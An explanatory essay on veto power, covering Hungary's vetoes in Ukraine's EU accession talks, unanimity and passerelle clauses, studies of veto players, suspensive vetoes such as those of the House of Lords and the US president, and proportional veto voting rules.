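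In July Hungary agreed to open the cluster on external relations in Ukraine's EU accession talks, but for months it blocked the clusters on the internal market and competitiveness. On 1 October a bill on education in minority languages reached Ukraine's parliament. Moldova Suverană's *Ungaria ridică blocajul în negocierile pentru aderarea Ucrainei la UE* reported that the member states' ambassadors then let both clusters move forward and expected the parliament to pass the bill on 12 October. The EU opened the clusters on 13 October, according to Euronews' *EU opens two more Ukraine accession clusters as Hungary lifts veto* (2026).

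Two weeks later Hungary refused to approve the last two clusters, although Ukraine had changed its rules on minority languages (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine’s last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut*). These clusters cover farming, the environment, energy, transport and regional funds. Hungary refused again in November, then withdrew its objections, which it had not explained, around 19 November. Diplomats thought the new government did not want to seem too accommodating towards Ukraine to people at home, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Ungaria renunță la obiecții și permite avansarea negocierilor de aderare la UE* (2026). The Ukrainian news site h.ua (2026) reported that Ukraine's ambassador in Budapest denied that Hungary had blocked anything and said it had only taken more time to study the matter.

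After the withdrawal, the ambassadors and ministers still had to agree on a common position, and a conference had to follow, before the clusters could open. The European Commission expected this in December. Any member can also block the later decisions to close parts of the talks and admit Ukraine.

The change of government made Hungary's vetoes shorter and mostly tied them to the subject under discussion. A candidate's treatment of minorities is a proper concern in membership talks, and the veto apparently helped to change Ukrainian law. This makes a better case for unanimity than Orbán's demands for money. But Ukraine still faced obstacles to membership after the concession, and Moldova, which has no such dispute with Hungary, also had to wait because the EU was moving the two countries forward together.

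North Macedonia changed its name in 2019 to end a long dispute with Greece, which had blocked its progress toward EU membership. The next year, Bulgaria blocked the start of its membership talks in a dispute over history and language. When a candidate satisfies one veto holder, another can still block it, and the concession may even encourage others to make demands.

### The case for and against unanimity

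Unanimity gives Malta, with about 0.1 per cent of the EU's population, the same power to block a decision as Germany. Governments of small countries value this veto most on subjects central to their economies or identity. Ireland, Luxembourg and Malta have resisted majority voting on taxes, for instance, and Ireland, Austria and Malta are militarily neutral. Supporters of unanimity also argue that a parliament should not have to answer to voters for a foreign policy that its own government opposed. A government outvoted on sanctions may enforce them badly, so a decision that every government has accepted can be more effective.

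But small countries also suffer from other members' vetoes. The Baltic states want strong sanctions on Russia, and one distant government can weaken those sanctions. When the EU is deadlocked, small states have fewer alternatives than large ones, which can act outside it. Small states may also find a veto hard to use, because a small government comes under heavy pressure when it stands alone. A majority rule that lets 13 small members block a decision together protects them from domination by a few large states, but it does not protect a small member whose concern nobody else shares.

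Critics of unanimity point to the concessions that a single government can demand. A Council that must decide unanimously is also, like the Sejm, an easy target for foreign powers. Enlargement could make agreement harder. If each government had an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing a proposal, 27 members would all agree 58 per cent of the time and 36 would do so 48 per cent of the time. This calculation is crude, because a new member whose views lie between those of existing members may not make agreement any harder, unless it demands a reward for its consent, as several members have done.

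Some proposals to end most vetoes include changes meant to reassure small states. In 2023 a group of French and German experts suggested using majority voting for nearly all policy and changing the thresholds to 60 per cent of states and 60 per cent of the population. Eleven states could then block a decision instead of 13, but states seeking to block one by population would need more than 40 per cent of the EU's population instead of 35. This would shift some power from large states to small ones.

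Another compromise is a veto that a government has to justify. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* already allows majority voting on a few foreign policy decisions, such as those that carry out an agreed position, but a member can stop such a vote for "vital and stated reasons of national policy". Nobody judges whether those reasons are good enough. Instead, the EU's chief diplomat looks for a solution, and if that fails, a qualified majority can refer the matter to the national leaders, who must decide unanimously. This procedure gives the Luxembourg compromise a legal form in foreign policy.

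### Using unanimity to end unanimity

The treaties contain a procedure, known as a passerelle (French for "footbridge"), for moving subjects to majority voting without a full treaty amendment. To use the general version, the national leaders must agree unanimously and the European Parliament must consent. Any national parliament can stop it within six months. A separate version for foreign policy also requires the leaders to agree unanimously. Neither version covers defence.

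A government that values its veto therefore has to vote to give it up. This part of Scharpf's argument has held up best, since the leaders have never used the general clause. Members did once use an earlier passerelle, in December 2004, when they unanimously moved most decisions on borders, asylum and illegal immigration to majority voting. They had agreed years before to consider the change after a transition period, so governments had time to prepare, and they kept their vetoes on other subjects.

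Enlargement may offer another opportunity to reduce vetoes, because admitting a new member also requires unanimity. A government that wants fewer vetoes could use issue linkage itself, by refusing to enlarge the EU until the others accept majority voting. This could work with governments that want Ukraine to join more than they want to keep their vetoes, but it would give those that oppose enlargement a second reason to reject majority voting. New members could also be admitted without a veto at first, which would stop the number of vetoes from growing but leave the existing ones in place. According to a report published alongside the New Union Post's *Ukraine and Moldova are ready to open Clusters 2 and 3* (2026), the EU's policy reviews before enlargement covered passerelle clauses, among other subjects.

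## What comparisons across many countries show

A single country's history rarely shows how much its vetoes mattered, because many other things also affected the outcomes. Researchers have therefore compared many countries to see whether vetoes are associated with fewer reforms, steadier economies or longer peace.

### Do veto players slow change?

In an early test, *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) searched a labour law database and an encyclopedia for laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries. He found only 75 significant ones for 1981–91, about one per country every two years. Governments produced fewer of them when their parties were further apart ideologically, and more when the government lasted longer or differed more from its predecessor.

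Seventy-five laws on one subject are a small basis for a general theory. For *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (2017), Angelova, Bäck and colleagues collected about 5,600 reform measures on welfare, taxes, labour and the economy in 13 countries over 20 years from the mid-1980s. They took the measures from more than 1,000 country reports and counted each concrete change separately, so a 2002 German bill that subsidised jobs for older workers and loosened their protection against dismissal counted as two measures. The average was about 18 measures per country per year.

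The researchers placed parties on a left–right scale by coding their election manifestos, then measured the distance between the two outermost parties in each government. Across all governments, this distance had no detectable effect on the number of reforms. Governments introduced about a quarter more reforms in years when the economy shrank, and they also introduced more the further they were on the scale from the governments of the previous four years.

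The theory fit minimal winning cabinets better. These are cabinets that would lose their majority if any party left. The predicted number of measures was 5.6 a year lower for a very divided coalition than for a government with no internal distance, such as a single party. This difference is about 32 per cent of the average. That is a large effect, but even the most divided of these coalitions would introduce about 14 measures a year.

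The theory may have failed for other governments because the study miscounted the veto players. It followed Tsebelis in counting every governing party and no opposition party. When Luigi Curini and Francesco Zucchini counted the opposition parties that supported a minority government, their model fitted the data much better. Changing the count after a failed test is more defensible here than it would normally be, because critics had disputed Tsebelis's way of counting years earlier, and his 75 laws had already shown the same pattern, with a statistically significant effect only in minimal winning cabinets.

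Budgets allow a cleaner test than laws because the previous year's figures show where policy started. Tsebelis and Eric Chang studied 19 rich countries between 1973 and 1990 and found fewer budget changes where veto players were further apart. Thomas Bräuninger found that veto players also affected changes in total spending over about 30 years. But Angelova and colleagues list studies that gave the theory little support. Bernhard Boockmann found that veto players had no effect on whether 17 democracies ratified 52 international labour conventions, and a study of important Irish bills from 1949 to 2000 found only a marginal effect.

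Veto players may affect the direction of reforms as well as how many pass. Michael Becher's *Constraining Ministerial Power* examined unemployment insurance and job protection in 20 countries between 1973 and 2000. It found that ministers moved these policies towards their own party's goals only when the veto players had similar policy preferences.

#### Large changes and small ones

Minor laws usually pass despite obstacles, so a count that includes them can hide the effect of vetoes. In the United States, William Howell and colleagues found that divided government, in which different parties control the presidency and Congress, cut the number of landmark laws by about 30 per cent. It made no real difference to the number of laws one step less important, and trivial laws became more common.

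Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, looked for a similar pattern in the constitutions of 94 democracies. He scored how hard each one was to amend, based on which bodies had to agree and by what majorities, and asked experts to rate the importance of past amendments. Countries with strict rules rarely made significant amendments. Among those with lenient rules, some made many and others few, since people may not want to amend a constitution even when the rules allow it.

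This contradicts Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, who studied 790 constitutions and found that amendment rules made no difference. They credited a country's "amendment culture" instead, which they measured by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. Tsebelis objects that they included dictatorships, which may ignore their constitutions, and gave every amendment equal weight. Both objections are reasonable, but his own evidence is uneven. For the most important amendments, the difference in average frequency between countries with strict and lenient rules fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most of the support came from the greater variation among countries with lenient rules. He also rated the amendments himself for countries where no expert replied.

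### What the counts leave out

Testing the theory fully requires knowing where the status quo is, but nobody can place a country's whole body of tax or labour law at one point on a scale. Angelova and colleagues estimated the status quo as the average position of the governments of the previous four years. This assumes that those governments moved policy to where they wanted it. If they were too divided to do so, as the theory predicts for some of them, the estimate is wrong.

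Policy can also change without new legislation. Jahn (2013), in *The Veto Player Approach in Macro-Comparative Politics*, points out that unemployment, trade and an ageing population all shift the status quo. If unemployment doubled and spending on benefits rose with it, a study of budgets would record a large change even though no veto player had agreed to anything.

As in Northern Ireland, counts of laws also miss the proposals that nobody developed. *Veto Players and Policy Development* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2023) presents a model in which writing a good proposal takes work, and people do this work only if it is likely to be worthwhile. In the model, both political sides develop competing proposals when veto players are moderate, but one side stops developing them when veto players are more extreme.

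Researchers also disagree on how to measure vetoes. Jahn distinguishes between counting veto points (institutions where someone could block a decision) and measuring how far apart the veto players' aims are. The two methods can rank countries in opposite orders. A country with five veto players who have similar aims scores higher on a count than a country with two whose aims are far apart, but lower on distance.

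Ganghof found that some indices also depend on choices their designers never justified. Evelyne Huber and colleagues, who argued that veto points hold back the welfare state, used a seven-point index on which the seventh veto point added as much as the first. A strong second chamber or strong federalism counted double, which raised the scores of the United States and Switzerland, the two countries that best supported their argument. Other indices include from two to ten kinds of veto player and rank countries differently, so a researcher who tries enough of them will probably find one that correlates with the outcome being studied.

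Ganghof and Eppner (2016) note that second chambers with the same formal power, an absolute veto, seem to matter a great deal in some countries and hardly at all in others. Denmark and Sweden abolished such chambers, while Australia and Germany kept theirs. Researchers today can therefore study only the vetoes that survived, which may differ from the ones that countries gave up.

### Credible promises and slow adjustment

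Economists often value vetoes because they make a government's promises more believable. Suppose a country taxes mining profits at 30 per cent and has two veto players, one who wants 20 per cent and one who wants 40. Neither will accept a move in the other's direction. A company can therefore open a mine that takes 20 years to repay its cost without fearing that the tax will rise to 40 per cent after the next dispute. If there were only one veto player, who wanted a 20 per cent tax, the company would have to worry about who might replace that player.

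Then metal prices fall, and both players lower their preferred tax rates by 5 points, to 15 and 35. The current rate of 30 is still between them, so it doesn't change, even though both think the tax should be lower than before. If prices collapse and both lower their targets by 15 points instead, to 5 and 25, they can agree to cut the rate, but to no less than 20. The conflict that makes the government's commitment to the company credible by preventing a tax increase also prevents a cut until conditions get very bad. Whether this helps depends on whether the current policy is still a good one.

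Most of the statistical work has looked at the benefits of vetoes. Witold Henisz built an index of political constraints that rises with each additional independent veto, by less each time, and accounts for whether the same party controls several of them. In a 2000 study, Henisz found that countries with higher scores grew faster. A plausible reason is that investors were confident that governments would not suddenly change the rules. But prosperous countries may also find it easier to maintain independent parliaments and courts, so growth could explain some of the constraints.

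Philip Keefer and David Stasavage studied central banks, which many governments have made independent to keep inflation low. They found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation only where there were several veto players. A government that faces no other veto player can change the law or replace the bank's leaders when it dislikes high interest rates. Where several players must agree, the bank needs only one on its side to block such changes. Ganghof points out that this still depends on what the players want, since their number would make no difference if they all shared the bank's aims.

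Other studies show that vetoes can preserve bad policies too. Research by Daniel Treisman and Robert Franzese, summarised by Angelova and colleagues, found that countries with many veto players tend to keep their existing inflation or budget deficit, whether high or low. Tsebelis, quoted by Jahn, drew the same conclusion about growth, saying that veto players "lock" a country into the policies it inherited. If so, a positive average effect on growth would mean that the countries in the sample had mostly inherited policies that favoured growth.

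Andrew MacIntyre compared four countries in the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 and argued that investors may lose confidence in a government with either very many veto players or very few. In his account, investors lost confidence in Thailand because its fractious coalition could not agree on a response. They lost confidence in Indonesia and Malaysia because so few people could block the leader that policy became unpredictable. The Philippines, with an intermediate number of veto players, did better. Four countries are too few to establish a general rule, especially since their banks and debts also differed.

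There is less evidence that vetoes slow the response to crises in general. The study that found governments reform more in recessions averaged over all kinds of government and did not report whether divided coalitions reacted more slowly. Joel Hellman even found that in countries leaving communism, governments with more parties made more substantial reforms. He argued that people who profited from half-finished reforms wanted to stop there, and that a government that included other groups was harder for them to capture.

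### Do vetoes protect minorities and keep the peace?

Studies of power-sharing address a different question, because power-sharing rules are meant to reassure groups that fear each other. In *Safeguarding Democracy*, Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017) used data on 19 institutions to measure three kinds of power-sharing. They tested whether a democracy with more of each kind was more likely to survive the next five years. Their data cover 1975 to 2015, during which 37 democracies broke down.

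| Kind of power-sharing | What it includes | Effect in all democracies | Change in five-year survival after a recent civil war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Mutual vetoes, compulsory grand coalitions, reserved seats and executive posts, group shares in the army | None detected | Up 8.3% |
| Dispersive | Regional control of taxes, schools and police; elected regional governments; regional seats in an upper house | None detected | Down 19.7% |
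| Constraining | Judicial review, secure tenure for judges, religious freedom, bans on soldiers in parliament and on ethnic parties | Positive | Up 20.9% |

The last column compares a country at the 10th percentile of each scale with one at the 90th. In the full sample, a one-standard-deviation increase in constraining institutions raised a democracy's chance of surviving five years from 95.1 to 97.5 per cent, about halving the risk of breakdown. Constraining institutions also helped in each of ten especially difficult settings, including poor countries and new democracies.

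Inclusive institutions mainly helped after civil wars. They made elected leaders less likely to seize more power, but gave no detectable protection against military coups. In one of the study's checks, they made democracy less likely to survive in countries with no current or recent civil war. This fits the idea that guaranteed shares of power reassure former enemies but make governments harder to vote out.

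The results for regional self-government are the most surprising, since Lijphart recommended autonomy for each community along with the mutual veto. Regional power was associated with fewer military coups but more breakdowns through renewed civil war. In countries with a history of ethnic war, the estimated chance of surviving five years was 95.7 per cent with little regional power and 61.9 per cent with much. This may be because regional leaders gain money and police forces they can use against the central government.

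Gates, Graham and colleagues (2016), in *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace*, similarly found that only constraining institutions reduced the risk that a civil war would begin or resume. They argue that courts and civil liberties protect ordinary people, while the other arrangements mostly benefit political leaders. People who feel safe from the government are harder to recruit for a rebellion.

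#### Why this does not settle the case for mutual vetoes

These studies found stronger evidence for courts and rights than for inclusive power-sharing as a whole, but they did not measure the effect of the mutual veto separately. The veto is one of five items in the inclusive index, and countries with one of these items often have the others too. Reserved posts might keep the peace while vetoes cause deadlock, or the reverse, and the index would show only the combined effect.

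The data also mostly record rules on paper. Cyprus gets a high inclusive score for every year from 1975 to 2010, although the Turkish Cypriot seats in its parliament were empty the whole time. Bormann and colleagues (2019), in *Power Sharing*, separated formal rules from whether groups actually shared power, and found that the rules affected the risk of ethnic conflict mostly by changing whether groups did so. A veto is therefore unlikely to protect anyone if its holders cannot use it or others ignore it.

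The constraining index includes bans on ethnic parties, which may discourage politicians from stirring up hatred but can also stop a minority from organising to defend itself. The index therefore measures limits on political competition as well as protection from the state, so a high score does not guarantee that minorities are safe.

Graham and colleagues also tested Henisz's measure of how far the legislature constrains the government, and found no effect on democratic survival. So courts made democracy safer, but having more veto players in general did not. Judges can also block decisions, but they have to give legal reasons, and they have less to gain than parties do from withholding consent to win concessions.

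The hardest problem is that countries do not adopt these institutions at random. Strøm, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint*, found that inclusive institutions are common in countries emerging from conflict, while constraining ones are comparatively rare there. A simple comparison would therefore make vetoes look worse than they are, because countries often adopt them when the risk of conflict is already high. It would also make independent courts look better than they are, because they are easier to set up where people already trust each other.

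Graham and colleagues tried to correct for this by controlling for income, ethnic divisions and past breakdowns, measuring institutions five years before the outcome, and using features such as colonial history to predict which countries would adopt them. Their results held up, but no such method can fully account for how close two groups were to fighting when they signed a settlement. After a civil war, rival leaders may also refuse to accept a common court until each has a veto, in which case a country cannot simply choose the institution with the better record.

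## Vetoes that only delay or can be overridden

When a group will not sign a settlement unless it gets a veto, the other parties can offer it a weak one, such as a suspensive veto or one that a large majority can override.

### Why a power to delay is worth something

Suppose a law is worth 100 to the majority if it takes effect now and 90 if it takes effect in a year. The minority can delay it for a year but cannot stop it. If the minority offers to drop its objection in return for an amendment, the majority will concede up to 10, because a larger concession would leave it with less than the 90 it would get by waiting. If the minority had an absolute veto, the majority would concede almost the full 100.

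The same delay can be worth much more when an election is due. If the majority has a 40 per cent chance of losing power within the year, and the law with it, waiting is worth only 60 per cent of 90, or 54, so the majority will concede up to 46 to avoid the delay. During the delay, people may also find faults in the bill or its opponents may organise, and some of the majority may then change their minds.

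The majority concedes most to avoid a delay when it is in a hurry. An emergency measure may be worth 100 to it now and 5 in a year, so the power to delay it for a year is almost as strong as an absolute veto. A law that will stand for 50 years loses little by starting a year late. The minority must also be willing to wait. If it prefers the bill to the status quo and only wants changes, delay hurts it too, and the majority may refuse to concede because it expects the minority to back down.

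### The French king's veto of 1791

Revolutionary France let its king delay laws for years, which was far too long for an emergency. In September 1789 the National Assembly chose a suspensive veto over an absolute one by 673 votes to 325. Supporters described the delay as an appeal to the nation, because voters would elect new deputies before the king's refusal lapsed. Under the Constitution of 1791, which exempted taxes from the veto, a decree that the king refused became law only if the next two legislatures passed it again in the same terms. Each legislature was to sit for two years, so a decree that Louis XVI refused in late 1791 could not become law before 1795.

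Louis XVI vetoed decrees against nobles who had fled abroad and priests who would not swear loyalty to the constitution. In June 1792, with France at war with Austria, he vetoed two more, which would have deported such priests and brought 20,000 provincial guardsmen to a camp near Paris. His opponents feared that the enemy could reach the capital long before the veto expired, and the constitution gave them no quicker way to override it. A crowd broke into the palace on 20 June to demand that he withdraw his vetoes, and an armed uprising on 10 August ended his rule. The vetoes were not the only cause, since Louis had already lost much of the public's trust by trying to flee the country in 1791.

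### The House of Lords

Britain's House of Lords lost its absolute veto in 1911, after blocking the government's budget in 1909. According to the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts*, the principle behind the change is that the Lords may ask the House of Commons to think again, but the elected chamber should ultimately get its way.

The Parliament Act of 1911 let the Commons enact most bills without the Lords by passing them in three successive sessions, and an Act of 1949 cut this to two. In practice the Lords can delay a bill for about 13 months, according to the Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024). At least a year must pass between the Commons' first vote on the bill in the first session and its last vote in the second. That year starts while the bill is still in the Commons, so the wait after the Lords refuse it can be much shorter.

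The House of Lords can delay a bill for only a month if it deals solely with taxes or spending. The Lords keep an absolute veto over any bill to extend a parliament beyond five years. Without that veto, a Commons majority could postpone an election it might lose.

The Commons have overridden the Lords on seven laws.

| Law | What it did |
|---|---|
| Government of Ireland Act 1914 | Gave Ireland its own parliament, but never took effect |
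| Welsh Church Act 1914 | Ended the Church of England's official status in Wales |
| Parliament Act 1949 | Cut the Lords' delay from about two years to one |
| War Crimes Act 1991 | Let British courts try suspected Nazi war criminals |
| European Parliamentary Elections Act 1999 | Introduced party lists for European elections |
| Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 2000 | Lowered the age of consent for sex between men to 16 |
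| Hunting Act 2004 | Banned hunting with dogs in England and Wales |

The delay mattered most in Ireland. The Commons first passed the Irish bill in January 1913. By the time it became law in September 1914, unionists and nationalists had both raised armed militias, the government had offered to let Ulster counties stay out for six years, and the First World War had begun. Parliament suspended the law at once and later replaced it.

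A chamber with only a suspensive veto cannot use it to block a bill that weakens the veto. In 1948 the Lords twice rejected a bill to shorten the time they could delay legislation, according to UK Parliament, but the Commons used the Parliament Act 1911 to pass it. Some lawyers doubted that the Commons could use the 1911 Act to amend that same Act, according to the House of Lords Library, but Britain's highest court upheld the change in 2005.

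The seven laws are a poor measure of the Lords' influence. The Lords often back down because they know the Commons can override them, though the Hansard Society thinks nobody can accurately estimate how often this happens. According to UK Parliament, the Lords also by convention do not vote down bills promised in the governing party's manifesto. But governments also make concessions to save time. In 1949, for example, the Lords passed a bill to nationalise the steel industry after the government agreed not to take over the companies until after the next election.

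#### A bill that lost its majority

In 2026 a delay in the Lords probably changed the outcome for a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales end their lives. The Commons had backed it twice, by majorities of 55 and then 23. It ran out of time in the Lords that spring, according to ABC News' *UK lawmakers to vote again on whether to allow assisted dying* (2026). Supporters brought back an almost identical bill and suggested using the Parliament Acts if the Lords stalled again, but on 11 September the Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270. Janet Daby, a member who switched sides, said she had not been "entirely comfortable" with her earlier support, according to Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026).

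The Commons had backed the bill by 314 to 291 in 2025, so it failed because it lost supporters, not because the opposing vote grew. Opponents can argue that the extra year showed how weak its support was. Supporters can reply that the Commons had passed the bill and unelected members stopped it by letting time run out rather than voting it down.

### One third of the members: Finland and Denmark

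For most of the twentieth century, any 67 of the 200 members of Finland's single-chamber parliament could postpone an ordinary law until after the next election, when the new parliament could pass it by a simple majority. A government needed 134 seats to be safe from this, which gave it a reason to form a broad coalition or bargain with the opposition. The veto could delay a law for almost four years at the start of a term, but only for a few months near the end.

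Finland shortened the delay in 1987. After the 1991 election, the two left-wing opposition parties together had exactly 67 seats, enough to hold up the government's spending cuts. In 1992, during a deep recession, Finland abolished the rule for most laws, although a third of the members could still postpone cuts to basic social security for a few more years. Parties continued to form broad coalitions after the change. The government that took office in 1995 had five parties and about 145 seats, so fear of postponement cannot have been the only reason for such coalitions.

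When Denmark abolished its second chamber in 1953, it gave one third of the members of the remaining chamber (60 of 179) the right to put a newly passed law to a referendum. The law falls if a majority of those voting reject it and that majority makes up at least 30 per cent of the electorate. The government can withdraw the law before the vote. The constitution exempts taxes, budgets and several other subjects, so a minority cannot ask voters to keep a public service while rejecting the tax that pays for it.

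Members have used this right only once. In June 1963 the centre-right opposition forced a referendum on four land laws, and voters rejected all four. The rule helped a minority in parliament that had most voters on its side. A small ethnic or religious minority would usually have too few seats to demand a referendum and too few votes to win one.

A separate Danish rule resembles Finland's but covers only laws on the expropriation of property. One third of the members can hold back such a law until a newly elected parliament has passed it again.

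### The US president's veto

A US president's veto does not expire, but Congress can override it with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block an override. If Congress has adjourned and cannot take a bill back, the president can block the bill by not signing it. Congress cannot override this "pocket veto", although it can pass a new bill later.

The Congressional Research Service (2019) counted 1,510 regular vetoes and 1,066 pocket vetoes between 1789 and mid-2019. Congress had overridden 111 of the regular vetoes, or 7.4 per cent. According to the U.S. Senate's *Vetoes by President Donald J. Trump*, the combined total had reached 2,597 before President Trump issued two more in December 2025. Congress overrode only one of the vetoes issued after the 2019 count.

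The long-run average understates the share of vetoes that Congress has overridden in modern times. Grover Cleveland and Franklin Roosevelt alone cast more than 700 regular vetoes, many of them against bills that granted a pension or payment to one person. From John F. Kennedy's inauguration in 1961 to the end of 2025, presidents cast 268 regular vetoes and Congress overrode 39, about one in seven.

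Even a bill that passed without visible opposition may fall short of two thirds after a veto, because overriding requires members to defy their president, which is harder than supporting a local project. Two bills of December 2025, both vetoed by President Trump, would have cut what Colorado communities pay for a water pipeline and enlarged the Miccosukee Tribe's reserved area in the Everglades. Ballotpedia's *Donald Trump* records that both houses passed them by voice vote or unanimous consent. On 8 January 2026, Republican leaders found enough House votes to sustain both vetoes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Vetoes Survive Challenge Despite Republican Concerns* (2026). Fox News' *Trump calls for massive defense budget, addresses Greenland acquisition and Venezuela* reported that 35 Republicans joined all 213 Democrats in voting to override one of the vetoes, but the total of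 248 was well short of two thirds.

These totals understate the importance of veto threats. Presidents threatened to veto more than 800 bills between 1985 and 2014 and vetoed fewer than 150. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* found written threats in 24 per cent of the policy statements it examined from the Bush administration and 48 per cent of those from the Obama administration.

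The best evidence that threats change bills concerns riders, the policy provisions that Congress attaches to spending bills to force them on a president. In *Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders*, Hassell and Kernell (2016) followed hundreds of threatened and unthreatened riders from 1985 to 2008. They found that threats brought the final law closer to what the president wanted. Congress removed about half of the provisions that presidents objected to. LSE's *Why President Trump may threaten vetoes on spending bills* (2016) suggests that threats work partly because the president belongs to a party team, and a credible threat helps the party's members in Congress coordinate. However, presidents may prefer to threaten provisions that are already in trouble, which would make their threats look more effective than they are.

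### Six ways to weaken a veto

| Restriction | Abuse it stops | Protection it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Permanent obstruction | Any protection after the time runs out |
| Override threshold | Obstruction by one official or a small faction | Protection for groups too small to prevent an override |
| List of subjects | Blocking unrelated business to win concessions | Protection from harms that nobody listed |
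| Duty to give reasons | Blocking without explanation | Secrecy, which a frightened group may need |
| Judge of the reasons | False claims of harm | Protection when the judge sides with the majority |
| Limited number of uses | Routine blocking | Protection once the group has used them all |

The time limit on a delaying veto can vary with the subject, as it does for the House of Lords. A veto that can be overridden protects little unless the override threshold is high. In six US states, including Kentucky and Tennessee, a simple majority of each house's members can override the governor, so a veto does little more than force a second vote. A two-thirds threshold is much harder to meet, though a small minority still needs allies or the president on its side.

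A veto rule can list either the subjects it covers or those it exempts. Denmark's referendum rule covers everything except the listed subjects, so it also applies to new kinds of law that nobody foresaw in 1953. The drawback is that minorities can also use the rule against laws that do not threaten them.

A duty to give reasons for a veto exposes bad motives but does not stop anyone from acting on them. The US Constitution requires a president who vetoes a bill to send Congress objections. Trump's message on the Everglades bill mentioned costs, but also complained that the tribe had "actively sought to obstruct reasonable immigration policies", which was a separate dispute. Price and Kinnard (2025) noted in *Trump issues the first vetoes of his term* that the vetoes had the effect of punishing people who had opposed the president on other issues. Congress still needed a two-thirds vote in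 each chamber to override them.

Ireland's president cannot refuse a bill on political grounds but may ask the Supreme Court whether it is constitutional. If the court upholds the bill, the president must sign it, and nobody can challenge the law's constitutionality again, even if a group can later show that the law harmed it.

American jury selection gives each side a limited number of vetoes. In most federal trials for serious crimes, the defence can reject ten possible jurors and the prosecution six without giving a reason. Since 1986, a prosecutor who appears to be rejecting jurors because of their race has had to give another reason, and the judge decides whether to believe it. A quota works less well in parliament, because the majority writes the bills. The majority could propose ten harmful laws to a group with three vetoes, or use up the vetoes with decoy bills. Belgium's alarm bell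 avoids this problem because each language group can use it once per bill, with no fixed total.

### A minority that always loses

The case for delay depends on the chance that time will change something. But a permanent minority may expect to keep losing elections to a majority that is united and in no hurry. If a law will close the minority's schools for good, a year's delay just keeps them open for one more year. The majority may lose only 2 percent of the law's value by waiting, so it will concede almost nothing to avoid the delay.

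One reply is that the minority can delay other bills as well. If it can hold up 20 bills and the majority loses 2 from each delay, the majority may give up as much as 40 on the school law to get everything through on time. But this is hold-up, since the minority would be delaying other bills to win concessions on the school law. Limiting the delay power to a list of vital subjects would prevent this, and would also remove much of the power's bargaining value.

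Defenders also argue that delay gives a minority time to find allies in the courts, the press or the majority itself. The assisted dying bill shows that a chamber can reverse its position without an election. But that was a free vote, in which members followed their consciences instead of party instructions. A disciplined majority that wins voters by being hostile to the minority is much less likely to be persuaded.

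Weak vetoes have one clear advantage for minorities that want to change the law, because their opponents have less power to block them. Irish nationalists were a minority in the United Kingdom, and their opponents used the Lords to delay self-government. The nationalists would have been even worse off if the Lords had kept an absolute veto. A minority that fears a new law, however, needs a strong veto of its own.

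A constitution can try to meet both needs by allowing only delay on most subjects and giving an absolute veto on a few, such as a minority's schools or its right to vote. Under the Parliament Acts, the House of Lords can only delay most bills, but it can block a bill that would postpone elections by extending the life of a Parliament. A minority has to obtain its absolute veto while the majority still needs its consent, because a power to delay will not be enough to win one later.

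## Vetoes in proportion to group size, and their use on AI outputs

A proportional veto lets groups exclude some of the options on a list, and larger groups can exclude more. Under most voting rules, by contrast, a group can block every proposal or none, depending on whether it is large enough. The idea of a proportional veto dates from around 1980, and researchers have recently applied it to the statements and answers that AI systems write.

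### Striking options off a list

The American economist Dennis Mueller proposed "voting by veto" in 1978. Each member of a committee proposes one option, and the status quo is included as another. The members then take turns, in a random order, striking one option each. Ten members have eleven options and ten strikes, so exactly one option remains. A member who proposes the option that is worst for a colleague risks having that colleague strike it.

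In 1981 the French economist Hervé Moulin extended the idea to groups and to lists of any length. A group can block an option if the share of options that all its members rank higher, plus the group's share of the voters, is more than 100 per cent. A group with 30 per cent of the voters must therefore agree that more than 70 per cent of the options are better. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core. It is a core in the usual sense, except that a group's power depends on its size.

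With ten voters and five options, the rule gives groups the following power over the options they all like least.

| Voters in the group | Options it can block |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 5 or 6 | 2 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 9 or 10 | 4 |

Suppose seven of ten voters rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* and the other three rank them in reverse. To block an option, the three must prefer more than 70 per cent of the options to it. They prefer 80 per cent to *a* and only 60 per cent to *b*, so they can block *a* but not *b*. The seven need more than 30 per cent. They prefer 40 per cent of the options to *c*, and even more to *d* and *e*, so they block all three. Only *b* survives, although a majority ranks *a* first. The minority avoids its worst option but gets only its fourth choice out of five.

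### Finding the survivor

*Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) describes a procedure called Serial Veto that always finds an option in the core. Each option starts with as many points as there are voters, and each voter gets as many strikes as there are options. A strike removes one point from the remaining option that the voter likes least. An option with no points left is eliminated, and the last remaining option wins. In the example, each option starts with ten points and each voter has five strikes, one per round.

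| Points left | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| After round 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| After round 3 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the last round the seven use two strikes to finish off *c*, and *b* is the winner.

The reason striking works is easiest to see when there is one more option than there are voters and each voter has one strike. Suppose ten voters strike ten of eleven options and *x* is left. Each voter struck an option they liked less than *x*, because *x* was still on the list when they chose. Any three voters can therefore all prefer at most seven options to *x*, since the three they struck and *x* itself don't count. Seven is 64 per cent of the list, and the three would have to prefer more than 70 per cent of the options to *x* to block it. The same reasoning works for groups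 of any size.

The order of striking can change the winner. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) states that the core consists of exactly the options that would win under some order.

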